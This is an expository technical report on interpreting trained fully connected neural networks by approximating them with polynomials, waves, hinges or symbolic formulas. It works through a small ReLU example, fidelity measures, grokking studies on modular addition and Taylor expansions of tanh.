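# Approximating a fully connected neural network with simpler functions to see which inputs drive its output

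## The network as a function, and what it means to approximate it

An artificial neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the results of a set of blood tests, and returns one or more numbers, such as a predicted price or a score for each possible diagnosis. It computes its output through many simple operations, whose strengths are called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs roughly match known answers on a collection of examples. Trained networks often predict well, but it is much harder to say which inputs a particular network relies on, even with access to every weight. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calls such networks black boxes for this reason.

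Function approximation lets researchers study a network without interpreting its weights. They find a second function, built from simple pieces, whose outputs stay close to the network's, and study that function instead. The pieces may be polynomials, waves, straight-line segments or functions of only one or two inputs. Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *NN2Poly*, trace the polynomial version back to work by Chen and Manry in the 1990s. *How to Explain Neural Networks* (2021) bases its notions of interpretability on approximation theory.

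### From inputs to a decision function

In a fully connected network, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, the operations come in layers. Each unit of a layer takes a weighted sum of the outputs of all units in the layer before, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns the larger of zero and its input; another is tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. With x for the list of inputs, W for the table of weights of a layer, b for its biases and σ for the activation function, a network with two hidden layers is

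h1 = σ(W1·x + b1)

h2 = σ(W2·h1 + b2)

f(x) = W3·h2 + b3

*Neural Network Approximation* (DeVore, Hanin and Petrova, 2020) gives the same recursion for any number of layers, alternating weighted sums with activation functions and ending with a weighted sum. Without the activation functions, the three lines would reduce to one weighted sum of the inputs, and its coefficients would show how each input influences the output. The activation functions prevent this reduction, and there are many weights to examine. For example, a network with 784 inputs (the pixels of a 28-by-28 image), one hidden layer of 128 units and ten outputs has 785 × 128 + 129 × 10 = 101,770 weights and biases.

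A network that predicts a quantity returns f(x) as its answer. A classifier computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The classifier then predicts the class with the highest probability. The decision function is the number or numbers that the network computes just before a decision, usually the class scores in a classifier. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses the term similarly for a set of linear classifiers, one per class, where the prediction is the class with the highest score. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so f without softmax still gives the predicted class.

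### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two units and no biases:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

Suppose that x1 and x2 are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean zero and variance one. For any number z, ReLU(z) equals (z + |z|)/2. Putting this into both terms gives

f = ½(x1 + x2 + |x1 + x2|) − ½(x1 − x2 + |x1 − x2|) = x2 + ½(|x1 + x2| − |x1 − x2|)

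If x1 and x2 have the same sign, |x1 + x2| is the sum of their sizes and |x1 − x2| is the difference, so the bracket comes to twice the smaller size. If they have opposite signs, the two absolute values trade places and the bracket comes to minus twice the smaller size. Hence

f = x2 + sign(x1·x2)·min(|x1|, |x2|)

where sign is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative ones and 0 for zero. At (1, 1) the original form gives ReLU(2) − ReLU(0) = 2 and the new one gives 1 + 1 = 2. At (1, −1) they give 0 − 2 and −1 − 1, both −2. At (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) the output is 0.

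The first term depends on x2 alone (a main effect), and the second depends on both inputs jointly (an interaction). The second term cannot be rewritten as a function of x1 plus a function of x2. In any such sum, moving x2 from −1 to 1 would change the output by the same amount for every x1, but here the move adds 4 when x1 is 1 and nothing when x1 is −1. x1 has no main effect. Flipping the sign of x2 flips the sign of the interaction term, so for each fixed x1 that term averages to zero over x2.

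### Why the weights are hard to read

The effect of a small increase in x1 depends on which hidden units are active, which in turn depends on both inputs. The increase raises the output at (1, 2), lowers it by the same amount at (1, −2), and leaves it unchanged at (2, 1). These differences aren't apparent from the weights, because both hidden units receive x1 with a weight of 1.

Researchers have nevertheless proposed formulas that compute an input's importance from the weights. The simplest adds up the absolute values of the weights leaving the input. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) argues that a large weight in the first layer means little if the weights after it are small, and that it is better to multiply the weights along each path from input to output. Two well-known formulas use these products. Olden's adds them up with their signs,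 while Garson's takes their absolute values and divides the credit for each hidden unit among the inputs in proportion to those values. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021) applies both formulas to networks that forecast radon levels in an underground laboratory.

On the example network, Olden's formula gives x1 an importance of 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0 and x2 an importance of 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2. The zero correctly describes the average direction of x1's effect, but it is badly wrong if taken to mean that x1 is irrelevant, because with x2 fixed at 1, moving x1 from −1 to 1 takes the output from 0 to 2. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes that the method ignores all biases and activation functions, and without its ReLUs the example network would be 2·x2. Garson's formula gives the two inputs equal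 shares, which misses that x2 acts both alone and jointly with x1, while x1 acts only jointly with x2.

A worse defect of Garson's shares is that they can change when f does not. Adding two hidden units to the network that both compute ReLU(x1), with output weights of 1 and −1, leaves f the same at every input because the units cancel, but it raises the share of x1 from a half to three quarters. Adding a cancelling pair that computes ReLU(x2) instead would lower it to a quarter.

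Cancelling pairs are one of many ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue these ways for networks with one hidden layer. For example, one can double the weights into a ReLU unit and halve the weights out of it, or split a unit into copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original's. The activity of the hidden units is ambiguous too. In small networks that solve the exclusive-or task, Theiss and colleagues measured how similar the hidden activity was for each pair of inputs. They found that these patterns of similarity could be nearly uncorrelated between two networks with exactly the same function, and highly correlated between networks with different functions. They also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing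 the weights with the smallest norm removes the ambiguity, so hidden activity can serve as evidence with that extra assumption.

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) draws a similar contrast between networks with hand-set weights, where each weight has a known role, and networks trained to compute the same function, whose units may be out of order, rescaled and entangled. The paper emphasizes that H hidden units can be ordered in H! ways. Order seems to be the smallest difficulty, since relabelling the units doesn't change the product of weights along any path. Entanglement is more serious, and it gets worse with depth. According to the variable-selection paper, weight-based measures are likely to work poorly in deeper networks, because the weights leaving a unit don't indicate its importance on inputs for which the unit is inactive.

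The weights determine the function completely, and the algebra for the example started from them alone. The problem comes from interpreting each weight separately. A description of the function itself avoids this problem because two networks that agree at every input have the same closest approximation, even if their weights are very different.

### The approximant and its error

To make "closest approximation" precise, one first picks a fixed set of simple functions φ1, …, φM, the basis functions. The approximant is a weighted sum of them that stands in for the network:

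g(x) = c0 + c1·φ1(x) + … + cM·φM(x)

With the basis functions x1, x2 and x1·x2, for example, an approximant consists of four numbers. The main advantage of the coefficients over the weights is that each belongs to a function whose meaning is clear in advance. *Exploiting Spline Models for the Training of Fully Connected Layers* (2021) works in the opposite direction, fitting a sum of this form first and then converting it into a neural network, and it treats a larger coefficient as a sign of a more important input. However, coefficients are comparable only when the basis functions vary over similar ranges. Recording x2 in a unit a thousand times smaller multiplies its values by a thousand and divides its coefficient by the same factor, though its influence is unchanged.

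Closeness also needs a definition, and the usual one is an average. The input distribution is the probability distribution over inputs on which one averages the error. The mean squared error is then

MSE = E[(f(x) − g(x))²]

where E stands for the average over that distribution. Since its size depends on the scale of the output, it is common to divide it by the variance of f(x). The result is the fraction of variance unexplained, FVU = MSE / Var(f), and R² = 1 − FVU. An approximant that matches the network perfectly has an FVU of 0. One that returns the network's average output everywhere has an FVU of 1, and a really poor approximant can do worse than that. For a network with several outputs, one can compute the figure for each output or pool the errors and variances.

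The approximant g(x) = x2 drops the joint term from the example network. The sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are independent normal variables, each with variance 2, and the ReLU of each has variance 1 − 1/π, so f has variance 2 − 2/π, about 1.363. The term x2 contributes 1 of this and is uncorrelated with the joint term, so the error is 1 − 2/π, about 0.363. This gives an FVU of 0.267 and an R² of 0.733.

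If each input is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, the same network outputs 2, −2, 0 or 0, with variance 2. The same approximant is always off by exactly 1, so the FVU is 0.5. An R² is therefore incomplete without the input distribution used to compute it. R² is also an average, so it can be high even when the errors on particular inputs are large. It measures fidelity, the agreement between approximant and network, so an approximant can have an R² near 1 and still be wrong about the world wherever the network is wrong.

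In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) found that quadratic approximants explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They modelled the inputs as a mixture of normal distributions that imitates the digit images. They argue that assuming normality keeps the approximant from fitting peculiarities of the training set, but accept that the assumption will not suit every application.

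### Explaining a trained network or training a simple one

Another way to get a readable model is to build one that is simple from the start. In their survey *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) distinguish post-hoc analysis, which explains an existing model, from the construction of interpretable models. Additive networks belong to the second kind. They typically give each input its own small network and add up the results, so each input's contribution can be plotted separately. *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators* (2026) is a recent paper on these networks. Polynomial networks multiply their inputs together to produce a polynomial directly. In *All you need is SAMPAT* (2026), for example, the second layer computes products of polynomials and the third layer combines them linearly.

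If a hospital already uses a network, an additive model trained from scratch on the same patients may predict equally well but rely on different inputs, and it would then be a poor guide to the network in use. Morala and colleagues also distinguish between training a new model and explaining an existing network, and their method represents the existing network as a polynomial. From here on, this report deals with networks that have already been trained.

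The rewritten form of the example agrees with the network at every input and is still easier to read. Fan and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a post-hoc explanation must be somewhat inaccurate because a perfectly accurate one would be the original model. But we cannot expect such a short exact form for a network with a hundred thousand weights, and there the practical question is how much accuracy we lose for a given degree of simplicity.

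Universal approximation theorems do not resolve that issue. They show that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired, but DeVore and colleagues point out that polynomials and splines (polynomial pieces joined end to end) can do the same. So some polynomial approximates any given network on such a region, but the theorems do not guarantee a short one. Even a quadratic in 784 inputs has 307,720 second-degree terms, three times the number of weights in the network counted earlier.

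### What to ask of the description

People usually want to know which inputs matter, in what direction they push the output, and whether they act alone or jointly. For the example network, we can answer these questions from the rewritten form. Both inputs matter. Raising x2 never lowers the output. Raising x1 never lowers the output when x2 is positive and never raises it when x2 is negative, so the direction of x1's effect depends on x2.

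A larger network takes more work. We first choose the output to study, the input distribution and the basis. We can then compute the coefficients from the weights, using a Taylor expansion of the activation functions, or find them with a least-squares fit. For ReLU networks, we can also describe the function exactly as a set of linear pieces. Next, we divide the output into contributions from single inputs and from combinations of inputs, which is straightforward when the inputs are independent but contentious when they are correlated. Before drawing conclusions about the network, we also have to check that the approximation matches it closely enough. Depth complicates all of these steps, because each additional hidden layer applies its activation functions to sums that are already nonlinear in the inputs.

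## Choosing the output, the inputs and the basis

### Which output to approximate

If a network predicts a single quantity, that quantity is the output to approximate. For a classifier with ten classes, the options are the ten scores, the 45 differences between pairs of scores, and the ten probabilities that softmax computes from the scores. An input can strongly affect one of these and barely affect another.

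A single class score is the simplest choice, since it is just a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. But softmax ignores whatever the scores have in common: adding 5 to all ten changes neither the probabilities nor the predicted class. If brighter images raise every score by the same amount, brightness will look important in each score even though it has no effect on the decision. Subtracting one score from another removes the shared part. For two classes A and B with scores sA and sB and probabilities pA and pB,

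log(pA / pB) = sA − sB

so the difference is positive when the network prefers A to B, and its size is the logarithm of the odds. It takes hardly any extra work, either. If we fit both scores by least squares with the same basis functions on the same inputs, subtracting one approximant from the other gives the least-squares approximant of the difference.

The probability is harder to describe than the scores because softmax adds another nonlinear function. For example, with two classes, A and B, and inputs of 1 or −1, A's score minus B's might be x1 + x2 + 1, to which each input contributes separately. When x2 is −1, moving x1 from −1 to 1 raises the probability of A from 0.27 to 0.73. When x2 is 1, the same move raises it only from 0.73 to 0.95. The inputs therefore interact in the probability but not in the score difference. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with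 Symbolic Regression Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) recommends removing the final sigmoid (the two-class version of softmax) before interpreting a classifier, partly because gradients taken through it produce numerical artefacts.

A change in the score difference from 10 to 20 moves the probability by less than 0.0001, but such changes can dominate the squared error of a fit to the scores. Approximating the probability makes sense if a hospital acts on the predicted risk itself. The score difference is usually better for finding out which inputs determine the choice between two classes.

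### Where to average the error

Real data are the obvious input distribution, since the error is then measured on inputs that the network actually receives. However, 60,000 images cannot determine the 308,505 coefficients of a quadratic in 784 pixels without further assumptions. Real inputs are also correlated, and some never vary. If a corner pixel is 0 in every image, any coefficient on it fits equally well.

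Another option is to draw inputs from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the data. This gives unlimited samples, keeps the correlation between each pair of inputs, and allows closed-form formulas for the coefficients of some networks, but it loses everything else about the data. A normal distribution fitted to images of digits will produce pixels with negative brightness and few recognisable digits, and the network may behave quite differently on such images than on real ones. The mixture of normal distributions that Belrose and Rigg used keeps more of the shape of the data's distribution.

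A uniform box, in which each input varies independently between a minimum and a maximum, suits engineering problems where any combination of settings can occur. It is a poor choice for a medical network, because a box for height and weight includes people two metres tall who weigh 40 kilograms. Such unrealistic combinations fill more of the box as the number of inputs grows, and training places few constraints on the network's output for them. *Learning simplified functions to understand* (Apolloni and Damiani, 2020) therefore restricts the inputs to the region to be explained.

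The choice of input distribution affects the coefficients even in the example network. The table gives the best approximation of the form a·x2 + b·x1·x2 under three distributions.

| Distribution of each input | a | b | FVU with x2 alone | FVU with both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −1 with equal probability | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.333 | 0.013 |
| Standard normal | 1 | 0.564 | 0.267 | 0.033 |

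When the inputs come from the normal distribution instead of the uniform box, the coefficient of x2 stays the same, but the coefficient of x1·x2 falls by more than half. Normally distributed inputs reach further from zero, where x1·x2 grows faster than the network's output, so a smaller coefficient fits better.

### Monomials and the number of terms

The most familiar basis consists of monomials, which are products of powers of the inputs, such as x1²·x2·x4. Morala and colleagues label each monomial by its exponents, so with four inputs this example is (2, 1, 0, 1). They interpret the coefficients as in polynomial regression, and consider the approach best suited to tabular data, where each input has its own meaning.

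A polynomial of degree Q in p inputs has C(p+Q, Q) terms, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Each term corresponds to a choice of Q factors from the p inputs and the number 1, with repeats allowed. With 54 inputs there are 55 terms at degree 1, 1,540 at degree 2 and 29,260 at degree 3. With 784 inputs there are 308,505 at degree 2 and about 81 million at degree 3. Keeping only the powers of single inputs would reduce the degree-3 polynomial in 784 inputs to 2,353 terms, but it would discard every interaction between inputs.

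Monomials also overlap, which makes their coefficients hard to interpret. For example, if x is uniform between −1 and 1, the best straight-line approximation to ReLU(x) is 0.25 + 0.5·x, and the best quadratic is 0.094 + 0.5·x + 0.469·x². Adding the x² term cuts the constant by more than half, although ReLU hasn't changed, because x² is positive on average and so accounts for part of ReLU's average value.

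### Orthogonality

Two basis functions are orthogonal if their product averages to zero over the input distribution, E[φi·φj] = 0. When every pair is orthogonal, counting the constant function 1 as one of the φs, the mean squared error of an approximant is

E[(f − Σ cj·φj)²] = E[f²] − 2·Σ cj·E[f·φj] + Σ cj²·E[φj²]

No term on the right contains two different coefficients, so we can minimise over each one separately:

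cj = E[f·φj] / E[φj²]

The other basis functions do not appear in this formula, which is why a coefficient keeps its value when we add terms. Each term apart from the constant also explains its own share of the output's variance, cj²·E[φj²]. In the ReLU example, replacing x² with (3x² − 1)/2 makes the basis orthogonal, and the fit becomes

0.25 + 0.5·x + 0.3125·(3x² − 1)/2

This is the same quadratic as before, but its constant is still 0.25.

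A basis is orthogonal only with respect to a particular input distribution, so the two choices go together. The table lists common pairings.

| Basis | Inputs for which it is orthogonal | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Legendre polynomials | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 1, x, (3x² − 1)/2 |
| Chebyshev polynomials | Between −1 and 1, concentrated near the ends | 1, x, 2x² − 1 |
| Hermite polynomials | Standard normal | 1, x, x² − 1 |
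| Fourier waves | Uniform over a full period | 1, cos x, sin x, cos 2x |
| Walsh functions | Independent, 1 or −1 with equal probability | 1, x1, x2, x1·x2 |
| Hinges | None in general | ReLU(x − t), ReLU(t − x) |

Legendre, Chebyshev and Hermite polynomials up to a given degree span the same functions as the monomials, so for a fixed input distribution the best approximation and its fidelity are the same in every basis. The choice of basis does affect how easily we can compute and interpret the coefficients. Chebyshev polynomials are popular when the largest error matters more than the average one, because cutting off a Chebyshev series usually gives nearly the smallest maximum error possible at that degree.

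For several inputs, we multiply functions of single inputs together. The products are orthogonal if the inputs are independent, but correlation between inputs breaks this orthogonality. If the inputs are normally distributed, we can restore it by switching to uncorrelated combinations of them, but each coefficient then describes a combination rather than a single input.

Walsh functions are products of inputs that take the values 1 and −1. There are 2^p of them for p inputs, and a weighted sum of them can represent any function of those inputs exactly. The example network equals x2 + x1·x2 on such inputs. With 20 inputs there are more than a million Walsh functions, so in practice one keeps only products of a few inputs.

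A hinge is flat on one side of a point t, called the knot, and slopes in a straight line on the other. Hinges and other splines suit functions with sharp bends, which polynomials reproduce only at high degree. Polynomials also tend to reach large values just outside the region of the fit, whereas sums of hinges continue in straight lines. But hinges overlap heavily, and the slope at any point is a sum over all the hinges active there, so a large coefficient may only be cancelling another one. A ReLU network with one hidden layer is itself a sum of hinges, but its hinges act on weighted sums of the inputs, such as x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 in the example. A function that takes only a few of these hinges can take many when the hinges act on the original inputs.

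### A few waves for modular addition

Small networks trained on modular arithmetic best show how much the length of a description depends on the basis. Addition modulo p means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p, so 100 + 20 modulo 113 is 7. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in that number's position and 0 elsewhere, and returns a score for each of the p possible answers. For p = 113, a polynomial in the two numbers would fit badly because the right answer drops from 112 to 0 once the sum reaches 113. Waves that repeat every 113 steps avoid this problem because they have the same value at 113 as at 0.

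Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. A transformer combines fully connected layers with attention layers, which pass information between the positions of a sequence, and this one had 512 hidden units in its fully connected part. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. It soon memorised them, and after around 10,000 passes through the training set it began to answer the remaining pairs correctly as well. This delayed success is called grokking. They then approximated the score for answer c, given inputs a and b, by

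Σ αk·cos(2πk·(a + b − c)/113), with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

and fitted the five coefficients αk by least squares. These five numbers explained 95% of the variance in all 113³ = 1,442,897 scores. At the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113 and every cosine equals 1. At a wrong answer the cosines take different values and partly cancel. For any fixed b and c, each cosine averages to zero over a, so according to this description neither input has a main effect and the scores consist entirely of interactions.

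The approximant was slightly better at addition than the network. Its loss (the error measure used in training) on the held-out pairs was 4.7·10⁻⁸, compared with 2.4·10⁻⁷ for the network. Part of the 5% that the approximant left out must therefore have been slightly increasing the network's loss. When Nanda and colleagues instead removed the five key frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance.

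In fully connected networks, the individual units are just as regular, but the list of waves can be longer. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives an analytic solution for a simple architecture, in which a complete set of waves reinforce one another at the right answer. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units on all pairs modulo 23. The weights into and out of each unit followed cosines of a single frequency, but the units together used all 11 available frequencies.

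*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) explains much of this difference by comparing fully connected networks and transformers with one to four layers. A fully connected network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs uses about half as many frequencies as the modulus, which would be about 56 for addition modulo 113. If the network has more hidden layers, or learns its own encoding of the inputs, the number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so the network's description is shorter. The paper proves that so few frequencies are enough by showing that randomly chosen waves are unlikely to line up at any wrong answer.

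A network that uses every frequency may still have a short description in another basis. He and colleagues studied an idealised version of their network, with squares in place of ReLUs and perfectly balanced waves. They proved that its scores equal a constant, plus a spike at the right answer and two spikes half as high at 2a and 2b modulo p. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the tall spike is at 8 and the smaller ones are at 6 and 10. Each smaller spike depends on only one input, so this network does have main effects, but they don't help it find the sum.

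Later studies confirm that waves describe these networks well, but they also show that it is easy to mistake a correct description of the task for a correct description of the network. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units to add modulo 31, holding out 40% of the pairs. They varied the training rule so that the first hidden layer effectively used about 154 units in some networks and 254 in others. In both cases, a fitted sum of waves classified every held-out pair correctly. The networks themselves averaged 99.8% and 97.6% accuracy, respectively, so the fit to the networks that used more units was right on some pairs that those networks got wrong.

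Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, provides a more extreme case. The networks had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and learned addition modulo 97 from 15 different random starts. Their input weights were close to square waves, which jump between two levels, rather than the smooth cosines earlier researchers had described. Swaroop read the frequency and phase of each unit's waves from its weights, then replaced the input weights with ideal square waves and the output weights with ideal cosines. Accuracy on held-out pairs hardly changed, at 99.9%. But when 30% of the training labels were wrong, the trained networks averaged 0.40% on held-out pairs while the idealised versions averaged 95.8%. Swaroop takes this as evidence that training had already encoded the right algorithm. However, the idealised versions are useless as approximations of these networks,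 because on average the two must disagree on at least 95% of the held-out pairs.

A poorly chosen basis can also make a description long. Earlier researchers had reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use waves of every frequency. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 113 and found the same thing when the numbers were in their usual order, with no frequency standing out in the learned encoding of the inputs. But every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by exponent, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 hidden units had more than 85% of their energy at a single frequency, up from none in the usual order. The result held for ten different primes, with four to seven key frequencies each, and for about 80% of the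 random starts for 113.

Nguyen knew which order to try from the mathematics of multiplication. We have no such theory for a network that predicts diagnoses or house prices, so if a description is long, we can't easily tell whether the function is complicated or the basis is wrong.

### Fitting the approximant from queries alone

The simplest way to compute an approximant needs no access to the weights. We draw N inputs from the chosen distribution, run the network on them and record the outputs. We then evaluate the basis functions at the same inputs and choose the coefficients that minimise

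(1/N)·Σ (f(x) − g(x))² + λ·Σ |cj|

where the first sum runs over the sampled inputs and the second over the coefficients other than the constant. The second sum is a sparsity penalty, which statisticians call the lasso. As λ increases, more coefficients become exactly zero and the description gets shorter. The basis functions should have equal variance before the fit, since otherwise the penalty favours those with large values. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that survive, so it is common to refit them afterwards without it. The last step is to compute the FVU on fresh samples.

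Fitting the approximation is easier than ordinary regression because the outputs contain no noise and we can generate as many as we like. We can increase the number of samples, N, until the error on fresh samples stops falling. Any remaining error is due to the basis or the penalty. For the example network with uniform inputs between −1 and 1, a cubic has C(5, 3) = 10 terms, and the exact least-squares solution is x2 + 1.2·x1·x2, so the other eight coefficients are zero. In a finite sample those eight would be small but nonzero, and a modest penalty would remove them. The FVU stays at 0.013 however many samples we draw, because no cubic can reproduce the network's creases.

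Apolloni and Damiani propose a particularly simple variant. They fit a separate low-degree polynomial in each input to the trained network's output, then combine these polynomials in a second linear regression. They also replace neighbouring input values with their average, and suggest that people can follow a formula with at most five variables and parameters. In one test, they calculated the outputs from a known formula in six inputs, without training a network, and found that cubics did hardly better than quadratics. The method's main weakness is that it leaves out interactions. On the example network with normal inputs, it could only identify x2, whatever the degree of the polynomials.

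### Adaptive hinges and symbolic regression

Instead of fixing the basis in advance, one can let the fitting procedure choose it. Multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, do this with hinges. As *Exploiting Spline Models for the Training of Fully Connected Layers* describes the method, it starts from a constant and repeatedly adds a pair of hinges, ReLU(xj − t) and ReLU(t − xj), each multiplied by a function already in the model. At every step it picks the input, the knot and the existing function that give the best fit. Multiplying hinges in different inputs creates interactions, and the user sets an upper limit on how many hinges a product may contain. Once the model has reached its maximum size, MARS deletes functions one at a time and keeps the best of the resulting models according to the criterion

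GCV = Σ (y − g(x))² / (1 − C/N)²

where y is the recorded output and C the effective number of parameters. The denominator penalises large models to prevent overfitting. With a network to query, we can also compare the models directly on fresh samples.

The spline paper allows only one hinge per product, so that it can convert the result into a ReLU network. This restriction would worsen the fit in the example, where no sum of functions of single inputs fits better than x2 alone. Allowing products of two hinges solves this problem, but the search can still miss an interaction between inputs that have no main effects. If the network computed only the joint term, no hinge in a single input would reduce the error, and the first step towards the right product would depend on chance variation in the sample.

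Symbolic regression goes further and searches for a formula. The user supplies building blocks such as addition, multiplication, exponentials and sines. The program combines them into candidate formulas, usually with a genetic algorithm that alters and recombines the most successful ones. It returns several formulas that trade accuracy against length. Wetzel lists PySR, GPLearn and Operon among the available programs. If the building blocks include signs, absolute values and minimums, a search could recover the exact form of the example, x2 + sign(x1·x2)·min(|x1|, |x2|). With only addition and multiplication, it could return only polynomials. The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with their length, so a search can fail to find a short formula even when one exists.

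A classifier's score can be hard to fit with a formula. If a network separates points inside a circle from points outside it, its score may be any increasing function of x1² + x2², and the formula would have to reproduce any irregularities in that function. Wetzel instead fits the direction of the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes with each input. If f = φ(g) for an increasing function φ, then ∇f = φ′(g)·∇g, so the gradients of f and g point the same way wherever they are not zero. A search for formulas whose gradients have the same directions as the network's can therefore find x1² + x2² whatever φ is. This identifies which quantity the decision depends on but not how strongly the score responds to it. Wetzel also advises against ReLU in the hidden layers because its abrupt change of slope disturbs the gradients.

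### When the weights help

Queries are enough when the basis is small. They work for networks of any depth and with any activation function, even if the weights are private. Large bases are harder to fit. Solving for all the coefficients of a quadratic in 784 inputs at once involves a matrix with about 95 billion entries. With an orthogonal basis, we can avoid this matrix by averaging f·φj over the samples to estimate each coefficient, but every estimate has a small random error. Over the quadratic's 308,505 coefficients, these errors add up to very roughly 308,505/N of the network's variance, where N is the number of samples, so reducing them to 1% takes about 30 million samples.

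Random samples can also miss a hidden unit that is active only on rare inputs, but inspecting the weights can reveal it. The weights may suggest a basis, as they did when Swaroop and Nguyen looked for waves in them. For some networks, the weights give the coefficients without sampling, either through a Taylor expansion of the activation functions or, when the inputs are normally distributed, through closed-form formulas.

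## Computing a polynomial from the weights by Taylor expansion

If a network's activation functions were polynomials, the whole network would be a polynomial too, because weighted sums and compositions of polynomials are polynomials. We could then find its coefficients by multiplying out the brackets. Activation functions such as tanh are not polynomials, but a polynomial can approximate them closely over a limited range.

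Chen and Manry (1991), in *Power series analyses of back-propagation neural networks*, modelled each hidden unit as a power series, a sum of multiples of u, u², u³ and so on, where u is the weighted sum that enters the unit's activation function. They used the series to find the degree of the polynomial that approximates the whole network, and they could prune any unit whose series was constant or linear. Chen and Manry (1993), in *Conventional modeling of the multilayer perceptron using polynomial basis functions*, then wrote the outputs of several trained networks as polynomials in the inputs.

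Chen and Manry found the coefficients of each series by least squares. In *Towards a mathematical framework to inform Neural Network modelling via Polynomial Regression*, Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021) instead used a Taylor expansion, which needs only the derivatives of the activation function at a single point. They were building on *Polynomial Regression As an Alternative to Neural Nets*, in which Cheng, Khomtchouk and colleagues (2018) claimed that neural networks are in essence a form of polynomial regression. Cheng and colleagues argued for this informally and gave no formula for converting one into the other.

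### The formula for one hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer and one output computes

f(x) = v0 + Σj vj·σ(uj), with uj = w0j + w1j·x1 + … + wpj·xp

where w0j is the bias of hidden unit j and vj its output weight. The Taylor expansion of the activation function around zero, cut off at order q, is

σ(u) ≈ σ(0) + σ′(0)·u + σ″(0)·u²/2! + … + σ⁽q⁾(0)·u^q/q!

Substituting uj for u produces powers of a sum, which the multinomial theorem expands into monomials. Collecting everything that multiplies x1^m1·…·xp^mp, a monomial of total degree t, gives its coefficient:

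Σj vj · Σn σ⁽ⁿ⁾(0) / ((n − t)!·m1!·…·mp!) · w0j^(n−t) · w1j^m1 · … · wpj^mp

with n running from t to q. Nothing in the formula refers to data.

For tanh the expansion starts

tanh(u) = u − u³/3 + 2u⁵/15 − 17u⁷/315 + …

Take a single unit that computes tanh(0.5x1 + 0.5x2). To third order we need u and u³, where u = 0.5x1 + 0.5x2. The cube is 0.125·(x1³ + 3x1²·x2 + 3x1·x2² + x2³), and dividing it by −3 and adding u gives

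0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 0.0417x1³ − 0.125x1²·x2 − 0.125x1·x2² − 0.0417x2³

There is no x1·x2 term because tanh has only odd powers in its expansion. If the unit has a bias of 0.2, the same calculation gives

0.197 + 0.48x1 + 0.48x2 − 0.05x1² − 0.1x1·x2 − 0.05x2²

plus the same third-degree terms as before. In a tanh network, then, products of two inputs enter the Taylor polynomial only through the biases. A bias also makes the lower coefficients depend on where we cut off the series, because u⁵ then contributes to the linear terms as well.

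### Where the series fails

The table compares tanh with its Taylor polynomials.

| u | tanh(u) | Order 1 | Order 3 | Order 5 | Order 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.463 | 0.462 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.746 |
| 1.5 | 0.905 | 1.500 | 0.375 | 1.388 | 0.465 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 2.000 | −0.667 | 3.600 | −3.308 |

At u = 1 the cubic gives 0.667 where tanh is 0.762, which is tolerable. At u = 2, which the unit above reaches when x1 = x2 = 2, the cubic gives −0.667 where tanh is 0.964, so even the sign is wrong. Adding more terms improves the approximation at u = 1 but makes it worse at u = 2.

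The Taylor series of tanh(u) around zero converges only when |u| is less than π/2, about 1.57, even though tanh is smooth along the whole real line. This is because tanh(u) equals sinh(u)/cosh(u), and cosh(u) is zero at the complex number u = iπ/2, where i is the square root of −1. A Taylor series around zero converges only up to the distance of the nearest such point. Far along the series, each term is about (2u/π)² times the size of the one before, so the terms shrink by a factor of 0.41 at u = 1 and grow by a factor of 1.62 at u = 2.

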